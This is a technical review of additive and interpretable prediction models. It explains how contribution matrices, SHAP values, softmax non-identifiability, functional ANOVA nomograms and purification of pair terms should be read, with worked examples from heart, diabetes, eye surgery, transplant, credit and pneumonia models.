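In the three-patient example, smoking has a column variance of 0.14 and age 0.17, while the logit has a variance of 0.58. The remaining 0.27 comes from the covariance, because the smokers are also the older patients. Neither feature's variance includes it. (One way to distribute it is to score each feature by its column's covariance with the whole logit.)

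The other common measure is the mean absolute contribution, the average size of the centred contributions. For a yes-or-no feature it is $2|b|q(1-q)$, so it grows in proportion to the size of the coefficient, while the variance grows with its square. The two measures can rank features differently because variance gives more weight to features that matter a lot for a few patients. If 5% of the heart cohort had had a stroke and half smoked, stroke would have the larger column variance (0.032 against 0.011), but smoking would have the larger mean absolute contribution (0.105 against 0.078).

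Neither measure uses the outcomes, so neither can show that a model is right. Almodóvar and colleagues compare column variances in training and test patients for a model of diabetes patients, and take the similar rankings as a sign that it generalizes well. But the rankings will be similar whenever the features are distributed similarly in the two groups, which a random split almost guarantees. That model's AUC on test patients was 0.53, barely better than chance.

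Column variance also needs careful interpretation within subgroups, where Almodóvar and colleagues recommend using it to audit a model. Among women, the sex column has zero variance, although the model still gives each woman a logit 1.40 lower than that of an otherwise identical man.

### Why SHAP gives the same numbers

To check their ranking, Almodóvar and colleagues computed SHAP values for the same heart model. The two rankings agreed closely, which the researchers take as confirmation that their method is correct. But for an additive classifier, this agreement follows almost entirely from arithmetic.

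SHAP starts from the average output and reveals the patient's features one at a time. In the common interventional version, the features not yet revealed take their values from other patients, whether or not the resulting combinations are realistic. Let $S$ be the set of features revealed so far. The expected logit of an additive classifier is then

$$v(S) = \alpha + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x_{ij}) + \sum_{k \notin S} \delta_k$$

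Revealing feature $j$ replaces $\delta_j$ with $f_j(x_{ij})$ and changes nothing else, so the logit changes by $f_j(x_{ij}) - \delta_j$ regardless of the order in which features are revealed. The SHAP value is the average of this change over all orders, so it equals the centred contribution.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove this as a special case of a broader theorem. It holds however strongly the features depend on one another. They also tested it by training an additive model on travel data and running Kernel SHAP, a standard program that estimates SHAP values by sampling, on the model's decision function. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the shape function.

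Another version, observational SHAP, fills in the missing features only from patients who match on the revealed ones. For this version, the equality requires independent features. If the model in the three-patient example used only age, Patient 1, the 50-year-old non-smoker, would have a centred age contribution of −0.5 and a smoking contribution of 0. Observational SHAP would give −0.25 to each feature, because Patient 1 is the only non-smoker, so their smoking status reveals their age.

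Almodóvar and colleagues ran SHAP on the model's "prediction function" but do not specify whether it returned logits or probabilities. If it returned logits and they used the interventional version of SHAP, the SHAP values were the centred contributions, apart from sampling error. The usual SHAP ranking, by mean absolute value, would then be a ranking by mean absolute contribution, and the paper would have compared two summaries of the same matrix.

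Probabilities are not additive. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, describes a simple test for interactions that shows this. Take two patients and swap their values of one feature. Add the model's outputs for the original pair and subtract its outputs for the swapped pair. An additive model always gives zero. For patients 1 and 3 with smoking swapped, the logits give −1.5 + 0.3 − (−0.7) − (−0.5) = 0. The corresponding probabilities give 0.18 + 0.57 − 0.33 − 0.38, or about 0.05 before rounding. (Di Cecco's main use for the quantity is as a training penalty, which pushes an ordinary neural network towards additivity and so makes its SHAP values match its curves.)

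SHAP values for probabilities therefore differ from the centred contributions, but their relative sizes are often similar. For patient 3, interventional SHAP on the probability scale gives 5.8 percentage points to smoking and 11.4 to age, a ratio of 0.50. The centred contributions are 0.27 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.53. So the two rankings of the heart features would probably have looked alike whichever output the program used.

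Checking that the two rankings agree can reveal a programming error, but it can't show that the curves are right, because both rankings come from the same curves and neither is checked against who had heart disease. A better test would be to shuffle one feature at a time among the test patients and measure how much the AUC falls. Another would be to refit the model on a fresh sample of 1,000 people and see whether the ranking holds, which is easy with more than 250,000 records available.

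Almodóvar and colleagues also present speed as an advantage of their measure, since SHAP often requires sampling. That advantage disappears for an additive logit, because exact SHAP values take one subtraction per entry. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that for spline models, SHAP values are easy to compute for the additive score but #P-complete for the yes-or-no label that results from applying a cut-off to it. Computer scientists believe that #P-complete counting problems have no efficient solution. The label is harder to explain because whether a sum crosses a cut-off depends on all its terms together, so the features can't be treated separately.

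### An example from eye surgery

In *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for new-onset macular oedema*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 607 patients who had surgery for diabetic eye disease. Between 30 days and a year after surgery, 207 of them (34.1%) developed macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The researchers predicted this outcome using a logistic regression with five features. They computed each SHAP value directly from the identity, as the coefficient times the patient's distance from the mean, on the log-odds scale. They published the full equation and stated that the values explain predictions, not causes.

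The first column of numbers below contains their mean absolute contributions. The others follow from their published tables. The column variances come from the odds ratios per standard deviation. The last two columns use medians instead of means, so they are approximate.

| Feature | Mean absolute contribution | Column variance | Uncentred contribution at the median | Gap between patients with and without oedema |
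|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central macular thickness | 0.592 | 0.54 | 3.47 | 0.66 |
| Visual acuity | 0.494 | 0.38 | −1.57 | 0.51 |
| Glycated haemoglobin | 0.397 | 0.24 | 3.30 | 0.27 |
| Neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | 0.279 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.083 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Patients' retinas differ from the mean thickness by about 52 micrometres on average, which at 0.0115 logit units per micrometre gives the thickness figure of 0.592. Blood pressure is the weakest of the five features, and its coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet in the uncentred column, which gives the model's average vector, it appears to add a full unit to the typical patient's logit, more than the neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio, a marker of inflammation. Its contribution looks large only because the formula measures pressure from 0 mmHg, a value no living patient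 has.

The mean absolute contributions, the column variances and the gaps all give the same ranking of features here, but the proportions differ. Thickness is about 7 times as important as blood pressure by mean absolute contribution and about 50 times as important by variance.

The oedema model's baseline is as expected for a model without class balancing. A patient with the median value of every feature has a predicted risk of 26%, somewhat below the 34.1% of patients who developed oedema. By contrast, the heart model's baseline is more than double the observed share of patients with heart disease.

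Ma and colleagues give no margins of error for the mean absolute contributions, but each one is proportional to its coefficient, so rough margins can be derived from the coefficients' 95% confidence intervals. The resulting intervals are about 0.40 to 0.79 for thickness and 0.30 to 0.69 for visual acuity. They overlap too much to tell which of the two matters more to the model's predictions.

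## A diabetes model with three outcomes

Almodóvar and colleagues demonstrate most of KAAM's plots on hospital records of people with diabetes. The outcome has three possible values (classes) instead of two, so the model needs three contribution matrices. Reading one matrix alone can give the wrong direction for a feature's effect, and this mistake is easy to make with the paper's age curves.

### What the three classes are

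Almodóvar and colleagues call the three classes "diagnostic outcomes" and number them 0, 1 and 2, with shares of 53.67%, 35.15% and 11.18%. Every patient in the data already has diabetes, so the classes must distinguish something else. The dataset's documentation, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Diabetes 130-US Hospitals for Years 1999-2008* (2014), describes the goal as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Brandão's *Diabetes 130 US hospitals for years 1999-2008* describes a version with three outputs: no readmission, readmission in less than 30 days and readmission after more than 30 days.

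The documentation does not link these outcomes to KAAM's class numbers, but the numbers can be worked out. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (2014) and found that about 9% of patients returned within 30 days. Class 2, at 11%, is probably this group. In KAAM's formulas, inpatient, outpatient and emergency visits in the previous year all favour classes 1 and 2 over class 0. That makes sense if class 0 is the patients who did not return and class 1 is those who returned after 30 days.

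Almodóvar and colleagues write that higher values of glipizide, a diabetes drug, go with "increased risk" because they raise the curve for class 0 in the plots. If class 0 means no readmission, higher glipizide values go with a lower predicted risk.

### Softmax and one matrix per class

A model with several classes computes one score for each class. Every class has its own intercept and its own shape function for each feature, so the score of class $k$ is

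$$F_k = \alpha_k + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_{jk}(x_j)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{F_k}}{\sum_{l} e^{F_l}}$$

Papers often call $F_k$ the logit of class $k$, but it is not the logarithm of $P(k)/(1-P(k))$. One score has no meaning without the others. What does have a meaning is the difference between two scores, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

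$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(l)} = F_k - F_l$$

Each class has its own contribution matrix, so a patient has three rows in the diabetes model, one in each matrix. Summing a row gives the patient's score for that class, and each class's probability depends on all three scores.

### Adding the same curve to every class

Take any function $g$ of one feature, such as age, and add it to the age curves of all the classes. Each of a patient's scores rises by the same amount $g(x)$, which multiplies every exponential by $e^{g(x)}$. The factor cancels:

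$$\frac{e^{F_k+g(x)}}{\sum_l e^{F_l+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{F_k}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_l e^{F_l}} = P(k)$$

Every version gives each patient the same probabilities, so outcome data cannot be used to choose between them. In a two-class model with a single logit, only a constant can move between columns. In a softmax model, any function of a feature can be added to that feature's contribution to every class logit without changing the probabilities, and centring the columns does not remove this freedom.

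*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with six toy models that have three classes and one feature. In one model all the curves rise, in another they all fall, and in a third they oscillate. All six make identical predictions. As the feature increases, the first class becomes more likely and the other two less likely.

### The age curves in the diabetes model

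In Almodóvar and colleagues' formulas, age contributes −0.05 × age to the score of class 0, −0.112 × age to class 1 and −0.092 × age to class 2. Age appears to be coded in ten-year bands, from 0 for children under 10 to 9 for people in their nineties. All three curves start at zero and fall, so they are negative for everyone aged 10 or over. The three class probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot all decrease with age, although each plot read separately would suggest that its class becomes less likely.

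What the model actually does depends on which score falls fastest:

- Class 0 becomes more likely with age for every patient, because its score falls most slowly.
- Class 1 becomes less likely for every patient, because its score falls fastest.
- Class 2 becomes less likely for most patients, but more likely for those whose probability of class 1 is over 2.1 times that of class 0.

For the average patient in the paper's radar plots, the probabilities are 52.0%, 34.3% and 13.7%. Making this patient 30 years older changes them to 56.2%, 30.8% and 13.0%.

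Deaths could partly explain why older patients are less likely to return, because a patient who dies in hospital cannot be readmitted. Strack and colleagues removed stays that ended in death or discharge to a hospice and kept only one stay per patient, which left 69,984 stays. KAAM's sample came from a larger pool of 91,844 records, which may still include stays that ended in death or hospice discharge.

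The sign of a contribution can flip, as in this example of a patient in their seventies (age band 7). The age contributions below come from the published formulas, and the sums of the patient's other entries are invented. The second version adds 0.112 × age to the age curve of every class, adding 0.784 for this patient.

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other entries, both versions | 0.850 | 0.884 | −0.156 |
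| **Published:** age contribution | −0.350 | −0.784 | −0.644 |
| Score | 0.500 | 0.100 | −0.800 |
| Exponential of score | 1.649 | 1.105 | 0.449 |
| Probability | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| **Shifted:** age contribution | 0.434 | 0 | 0.140 |
| Score | 1.284 | 0.884 | −0.016 |
| Exponential of score | 3.611 | 2.421 | 0.984 |
| Probability | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

In the published version, age lowers the scores of all three classes. In the shifted version, it raises the scores of classes 0 and 2 and has no effect on the score of class 1. The shift multiplies all the exponentials by 2.19, so the probabilities are the same.

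A contribution of zero can mislead in the same way. The number of inpatient stays in the previous year does not appear in the formula for class 0, but each stay adds 0.189 to the class 1 score and 0.112 to the class 2 score. One more stay therefore lowers the average patient's probability of class 0 from 52.0% to 47.8%.

### Differences between classes

The age contribution for class 1 minus the one for class 0 is −0.434 in both versions of the example. This holds in general, because $g$ cancels from any difference between two classes:

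$$\big(f_{jk}(x_j)+g(x_j)\big) - \big(f_{jl}(x_j)+g(x_j)\big) = f_{jk}(x_j) - f_{jl}(x_j)$$

Being in band 7 instead of band 0 thus multiplies the ratio of class 1's predicted probability to class 0's by $e^{-0.434}$, or about 0.65, whichever version we use.

With two classes, one matrix of differences is enough. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{F_1}$ gives

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{F_1}}{e^{F_0}+e^{F_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(F_1-F_0)}} = \sigma(F_1-F_0)$$

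In the two-class heart disease model, the logit is $F_1 - F_0$ and each matrix entry is $f_{j1}(x_j) - f_{j0}(x_j)$, so adding the same function to both classes doesn't change the entries. A three-class model needs two such matrices, such as class 1 minus class 0 and class 2 minus class 0.

Almodóvar and colleagues write that one can extend their tools to several classes by repeating the procedure for each class. This works for the radar plot if all three matrices enter the softmax together, as they seem to, since the average probabilities in the three plots sum to 1. The shared function still affects the curves, the column variances and the distances between patients in a single class's matrix.

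### The remedy of Zhang, Tan and colleagues

The usual way to determine the shared function is to choose a reference class and subtract its curves from those of every other class. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains this for linear models, and the spline package mgcv plots its curves this way. The resulting curves are unique, but they can still mislead.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues found an example in records of all live births in the United States in 2011. Their model sorts infants into 12 classes: alive, ten leading causes of death, and other causes. With "alive" as the reference, the curves for all 11 groups of deaths fall as birth weight rises to 3 kg. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

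The curves look alike because each shows the ratio of a cause of death to survival, and survival drops sharply among the smallest babies. If survival falls from 99% to 50% while accidental deaths fall from 0.04% to 0.03%, the ratio of accidental deaths to survival still rises by about half.

To avoid this, Zhang, Tan and colleagues set two conditions for the curves:

- **Monotonicity:** wherever a class's curve rises or falls, the logarithm of that class's predicted probability must not move the opposite way on average, among patients with that value of the feature.
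- **Smoothness:** among all versions with the same predictions, the curves should have the least total variation, which is the sum of their squared slopes and squared jumps.

The post-processing step then chooses $g$ for each feature, one value at a time. Without the monotonicity condition, the smoothest choice is to subtract the average slope of the class curves. If this makes any curve slope in the wrong direction, the method uses the nearest slope that satisfies the condition for every class.

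Such a slope always exists. For one patient, the slope of $\ln P(k)$ is

$$f'_{jk}(x_j) - \sum_l P(l)\,f'_{jl}(x_j)$$

The sum is the same for every class. If we average it over the patients who share a value of the feature and subtract the result from every curve, each curve then has exactly the average slope of its class's log-probability.

After this step, the infant mortality curves differ much more. The risk of sudden unexpected death is only slightly higher for babies with low birth weight, and the risk of dying in an accident is lower for the smallest babies. The risk from congenital malformations peaks at a birth weight of about 1.5 kg and is lower for smaller babies. Medical experts confirmed these patterns.

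The same calculation works for age in the diabetes model. The average slope of the three curves is −0.085 per band, and subtracting it gives slopes of +0.035, −0.027 and −0.007. The signs of these slopes match the directions in which the average patient's probabilities change, so no further adjustment should be necessary.

Post-processing also changes how important age looks. Almodóvar and colleagues rank features by column variance within each class and report that age is among the most relevant in all three. When a feature's contribution is a straight line, its column variance is proportional to the squared slope. Post-processing reduces age's variance to about half its original value for class 0, a seventeenth for class 1 and less than a hundredth for class 2. Most of age's apparent importance for classes 1 and 2 therefore came from a shared slope that has no effect on predictions. Age's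 new rank would also depend on how post-processing changes the other features.

The monotonicity condition applies to averages, so a corrected curve can still be wrong for some patients. For example, the corrected curve for class 2 falls slightly with age, but for patients who are much more likely to be in class 1 than in class 0, the model's probability of class 2 rises with age. Two-class models don't have such exceptions.

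### Restricting the model instead

Newer work avoids the ambiguity by restricting the model before training. *Revisiting Incremental Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms with Applications to Mixture of Experts* (2026) studies models that use softmax to divide inputs among several smaller models. It sets all of the last smaller model's softmax parameters to zero, which amounts to choosing a reference class.

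*ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) lets the modeller assign a feature to a single class. A white blood cell count, for example, might enter only the score for blood cancer. If the feature's curve rises, the probability of that class also rises for every patient. A shared function would require adding the feature to the other classes.

Restricting a feature to one class's score can change the predictions, unlike post-processing. The feature can then no longer change the ratio between the other classes' probabilities. If age entered only the score of class 0 in the diabetes model, it could not affect how likely a readmission was to come early rather than late. The restriction would have little effect here, because the age slopes of classes 1 and 2 differ by only 0.02 per band.

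### A model that barely predicts

The analysis above explains how to read the model's predictions, which are poor. Almodóvar and colleagues report that KAAM had an AUC of 0.53 on the test patients (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.60), where 0.5 is chance. Its accuracy was 0.55, compared with about 0.54 for always predicting class 0. Logistic regression, a random forest and an ordinary neural network also had AUCs of 0.53, and Logistic-KAN had 0.49.

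The small sample of 1,000 stays is probably part of the reason. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested models on 77,975 records from a three-class diabetes dataset in the UCI repository, which may be the same data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that a model identifies correctly. Guessing among three classes gives 0.333. Their additive model reached 0.428, and boosted trees that could combine features reached 0.447. The features did not predict the outcome well, even with far more data and a model that could combine them.

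The model gave the patient in KAAM's radar plots probabilities of 49.1%, 36.2% and 14.7%, all within three percentage points of the average patient's. Class 0 was the most likely, but the patient was in class 1. The contribution matrices can split the small deviation from the average exactly by feature, but with an AUC this close to chance, the deviation is very weak evidence of whether the patient would return to hospital.

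## A heart transplant model with terms for pairs of features

The models so far had one term per feature. In a neural network or a large tree ensemble, the effect of one feature on the logit can depend on all the others. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) starts from five models that predict death within a year of a heart transplant, three of them black boxes of this kind. It turns each model into a nomogram, a chart that gives points for each feature value and converts the total into a risk. Some of the nomograms also have terms for pairs of features, and each such term adds a column to the contribution matrix.

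### Splitting any logit into terms

The method rests on a decomposition called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which writes the logit of any model as a sum of terms of increasing order:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + \phi_{1\dots M}(x_1,\dots,x_M)$$

To get the single-feature term for a donor age of 60, Pigot and colleagues set donor age to 60 for every patient in the training data without changing any other feature. They average the model's logits and subtract the average logit for the original data. For a pair, they fix two features at once, average the logits, and subtract the original average and both single-feature terms. The result is the part of the joint effect that the two features do not produce separately. In an additive classifier, the single-feature terms are the centred contributions and all other terms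 are zero.

With 22 features there are $2^{22}$ terms, or about 4.2 million, and they sum exactly to the logit. Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method in *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support*, where they point out that the sum becomes an approximation only when terms are left out.

Pigot and colleagues keep only the 22 single terms and the 231 pair terms, because a reader can inspect a curve or a heat map but not a function of five variables. The discarded terms add up to the truncation error, which in the worst case is the whole logit. For example, a model could have three independent yes-or-no features, each present in half the patients, and a logit that is 1 if an odd number of them are present and −1 otherwise. Every single and pair term is then zero, so the truncated model gives everyone a risk of 50%, while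 the full model gives 73% or 27%. The error is usually smaller in real models. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) found that single and pair terms often captured most of the variance in a model's output.

A logistic regression then selects among the 253 terms left, using them to predict whether the patient actually died. The LASSO, a penalty on the size of the coefficients, pushes many of them to zero, and Pigot and colleagues also drop any coefficient of 0.1 or less in absolute value. The nomogram's logit is the intercept plus each remaining term times its coefficient. Each term therefore keeps its shape from the source model and gets its weight from the regression on patient outcomes.

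### Accuracy before and after

The data cover 50,356 adults in the US transplant registry, of whom 10.0% died within a year. Pigot and colleagues trained on the 32,543 transplants from 2000–2016, used the 8,558 from 2017–2019 to choose settings such as the penalty, and tested on the 9,255 from 2020–2022. Splitting by date makes the test harder than a random split would, because the patients changed over time. The share in intensive care before the transplant rose from 29.5% in the training years to 55.1% in the test years.

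The table gives AUCs on the test patients, each with a margin of error of about 0.02. The short nomograms come from a stronger penalty and contain no pair terms.

| Source model | Source AUC | Nomogram AUC | Single terms | Pair terms | Short nomogram AUC (terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT, a published clinical score | 0.619 | 0.630 | 9 | 0 | 0.601 (5) |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 | 21 | 0 | 0.611 (9) |
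| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 | 20 | 10 | 0.636 (10) |
| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 | 14 | 8 | 0.621 (8) |
| Boosted trees | 0.646 | 0.644 | 19 | 7 | 0.635 (11) |

The researchers decided in advance that a nomogram should keep at least 90% of the amount by which its source model's AUC exceeds 0.5, with the whole confidence interval above that threshold. All five full nomograms passed and all five short ones failed. When the researchers refitted the short ones with a small neural network restricted to the selected terms, two passed.

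Pair terms do not seem to matter much for this outcome. An additive classifier with one term for each of the 22 features, trained directly on the same data, scored 0.645, practically the same as the neural network's nomogram, which has ten pair terms.

These AUCs show that the nomograms rank patients about as well as the source models do, but not that a nomogram gives the same patient the same risk. The IMPACT score predicted about 1.56 deaths in the test years for every one that occurred, while its nomogram predicted only 1.16, because the selection step had reweighted the terms to fit real outcomes. In the earlier version of the method, Walters and colleagues truncated a support vector machine (another type of black-box classifier) trained on intensive care data, and its test AUC rose from 0.732 to 0.794. The truncated model did better because it didn't copy the original, which had overfitted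 badly.

A contribution matrix explains a model only as far as its row sums reproduce that model's logits. The nomogram's matrix reproduces the nomogram's logits, but the AUC doesn't show whether it also reproduces the source model's. Pigot and colleagues acknowledge that individual risks may differ between the two models, and suggest fitting the terms to the source model's logits when someone needs a faithful copy. That would also copy the source model's miscalibration. They leave the comparison to future work.

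### A column for a pair

On a nomogram, one point is 0.1 logit units. Pigot and colleagues work through an invented patient using the short, refitted ten-feature nomogram from the neural network. Ventilator support adds 9.4 points, a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min (very poor kidney function) 7.2, congenital heart disease 6.4 and a high bilirubin 5.0. The other six features add 11.8. The total is 39.8 points, or 3.98 logit units. Adding the intercept of −2.24 gives a logit of 1.74, which is a risk of 85%.

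The full nomogram for the same neural network has 20 single terms and 10 pair terms, so its contribution matrix has 31 columns, including the intercept. One pair column combines creatinine clearance with whether the patient was in intensive care, elsewhere in hospital or at home before the transplant. Each entry depends on both values, so plotting the column requires a heat map or one curve per setting. Pigot and colleagues hypothesize that the risk from poor kidney function may depend on how ill the patient is. Each row still adds up to the logit, but this doesn't determine how much of a pair entry to attribute to creatinine clearance.

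### A two-by-two example

Suppose a model uses only smoking and whether the patient is 60 or over, and gives these logits:

| | Under 60 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Smoker | −1.2 | 0.4 |

Smoking adds 0.8 for younger patients and 1.4 for older ones, so no additive classifier can reproduce the table. Here are three versions of the same model with a pair term, and the row each gives for an older smoker:

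| Pair term | Intercept | Smoking | Age | Pair | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.6 for older smokers | −2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Subtracts 0.6 for anyone who smokes or is 60 or over | −2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Averages zero in every row and column of the two-by-two table | −0.95 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

All three give the right logit for all four kinds of patient. In the first, smoking and age seem to reinforce each other; in the second, they seem to overlap. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, build the same puzzle from the logical operations AND and OR. A single term can even change sign. *SCAN* (2026) gives the example

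$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2)$$

where the single effect of $x_1$ is positive on the left and negative on the right.

Centring the columns does not help, because the difference between a smoker's and a non-smoker's entries in the smoking column is 0.8, 1.4 or 1.1, depending on the version. In an additive classifier, that difference does not depend on arbitrary choices.

Lengerich and colleagues choose the split using the rule in the third version, where the pair term must average zero whenever one feature is held fixed. Their procedure, called purification, can start from any version. In the first, the pair entries for smokers average 0.3. Moving this 0.3 to the smoking term leaves −0.3 for younger smokers and 0.3 for older ones. The pair entries now average −0.15 among younger patients and 0.15 among older ones, and these amounts move to the age term. This leaves a pair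 term of 0.15 for older smokers and younger non-smokers and −0.15 for the other two groups. Centring the single terms then gives the third version.

The result depends on the cohort used for averaging. The calculation above weights the four groups equally. If only one in ten smokers and one in ten non-smokers were 60 or over, the smoking difference would be 0.86 instead of 1.1 for the same model. The rule also needs data on every combination, which is a problem when features are strongly correlated.

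Purification can greatly change how we interpret a real model. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on data from COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and purification reversed the sign of many single-feature terms. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified pair term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification moves less when a method fits the single-feature terms first, as in the pneumonia model in the next section.

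Even after purification, dividing a pair entry between its two features requires another convention. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes the common one, which gives each feature half, so that each feature's total is its Shapley value. The older smoker's 0.15 splits into 0.075 each, for totals of 0.625 for smoking and 0.725 for age. Giving the whole 0.15 to age would also preserve the row sum. With the equal split, a younger smoker gets only 0.475 for smoking, because that pair entry is −0.15. The credit for smoking therefore also depends on age, and one curve cannot show it.

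### Columns for pieces of text

A column can also stand for a piece of text. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) describes CALM, which predicts deaths in hospital from intensive care admission notes. CALM splits each note into eight sections, such as medical history and physical examination. A language model processes each section separately, and a small output layer for that section produces one score for death and one for survival. CALM averages the scores over the sections and adds a bias for each outcome. A section's contribution to the logit is its death score minus its survival score, divided by eight. It depends only on that section, so the row sums are exact.

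The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. With the largest language model K and colleagues tried, the AUC was 0.862, against 0.874 when the same model processed the whole note at once. The area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on the rare deaths, was 0.496 against 0.532. They also tried adding pair columns, one for every two sections. The best of four settings improved the area under the precision-recall curve for four of five language models, but usually not enough to match the whole-note version.

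The paper ranks sections by the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over patients. It doesn't centre the difference first, so a section that gives everyone the same large score would rank as influential. An uncentred constant might partly explain why the allergies section ranked as one of the two most influential.

K and colleagues also split the notes into 50 questions with short answers, which lets them compare the contributions of common answers. "Room air" and "Room air (RA)" mean the same thing, but the model gives them different risks.

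### A column for everything else

Another way to make the rows add up is to put whatever the readable terms miss into one extra column. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, do this for credit risk. Their model, findr, adds a neural network's output to the linear terms of a logistic regression:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + d(x)$$

Without a further rule, the network could take over part of any linear effect, just as a pair term can absorb a single one. The method therefore removes from the network's internal features everything that a linear combination of the inputs could reproduce. This also makes the residual column $d$ uncorrelated with the linear part, so the variance of the logit is the sum of their two variances, with no covariance left over. The readable share is

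$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{logit}(p)\big)}$$

Medina-Olivares and colleagues report it for eight public lending datasets. The table shows four of them, without the method's optional fairness penalty.

| Dataset | Logistic regression AUC | findr AUC | Neural network AUC | Readable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0.589 | 0.597 | 0.603 | 98% |
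| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.729 | 75% |
| Taiwan | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.777 | 53% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.850 | 0.856 | 40% |

On the Thomas data, a reader can ignore the residual column and lose almost nothing. On Give Me Some Credit, findr recovers nearly all of the neural network's advantage, but 60% of the variance in its logits is in the residual column, which cannot be split by feature.

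A coefficient can also mislead about direction when the residual is large. On the Taiwan data, Medina-Olivares and colleagues moved each feature in the direction that its coefficient marks as riskier. For the worst feature, this lowered the full model's logit for 47% of borrowers. At a 50% cut-off, the linear part alone would lead to a different decision from the full model for 8.4% of the Taiwan borrowers and practically none in UK Credit. The UK figure is not very reassuring, because only 4% of those borrowers defaulted. Hardly anyone would come near a 50% risk under either version, so the two would agree even if the residual changed the scores a great deal.

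## A pneumonia model in which asthma lowers the risk

A contribution matrix can split a model's logit correctly and still lead to a harmful decision if the model's training data left out how patients were treated. The best-known example is a model of pneumonia deaths that predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it, but other researchers had found the same pattern in the 1990s.

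### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health Care project looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight prediction methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and a history of asthma. About 11% of the patients died.

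One of the methods learned if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tuned it by penalizing a "low risk" label for a patient who died more heavily than the opposite mistake. When the penalty was 30 times as large, the rules labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 15 of these died, which met the clinicians' target of about 1%. But every patient in the data had been in hospital, and Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their method assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home.

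That assumption fails for asthma. Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the project's datasets, the program produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying than the general population. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of the general population. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

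The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they couldn't find out what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network's predictions might lead doctors to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the asthma coefficient.

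### The additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on the 14,199 patients and trained an additive classifier built from boosted trees. They also trained a version with ten pair terms selected from 1,035 possible pairs. The table gives AUCs on the test patients for this task and for predicting hospital readmission.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
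| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive classifier | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive classifier with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences between models on the pneumonia data are small for a test set with about 450 deaths, but the additive models perform no worse than the models that are harder to interpret.

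The asthma contribution is negative in the new model too. The 2015 paper plots it without giving a number. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to the same data and found that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, a contribution of about ln 0.8, or −0.22. A history of chest pain lowered the odds by more than 30%, and chronic lung disease by 18%.

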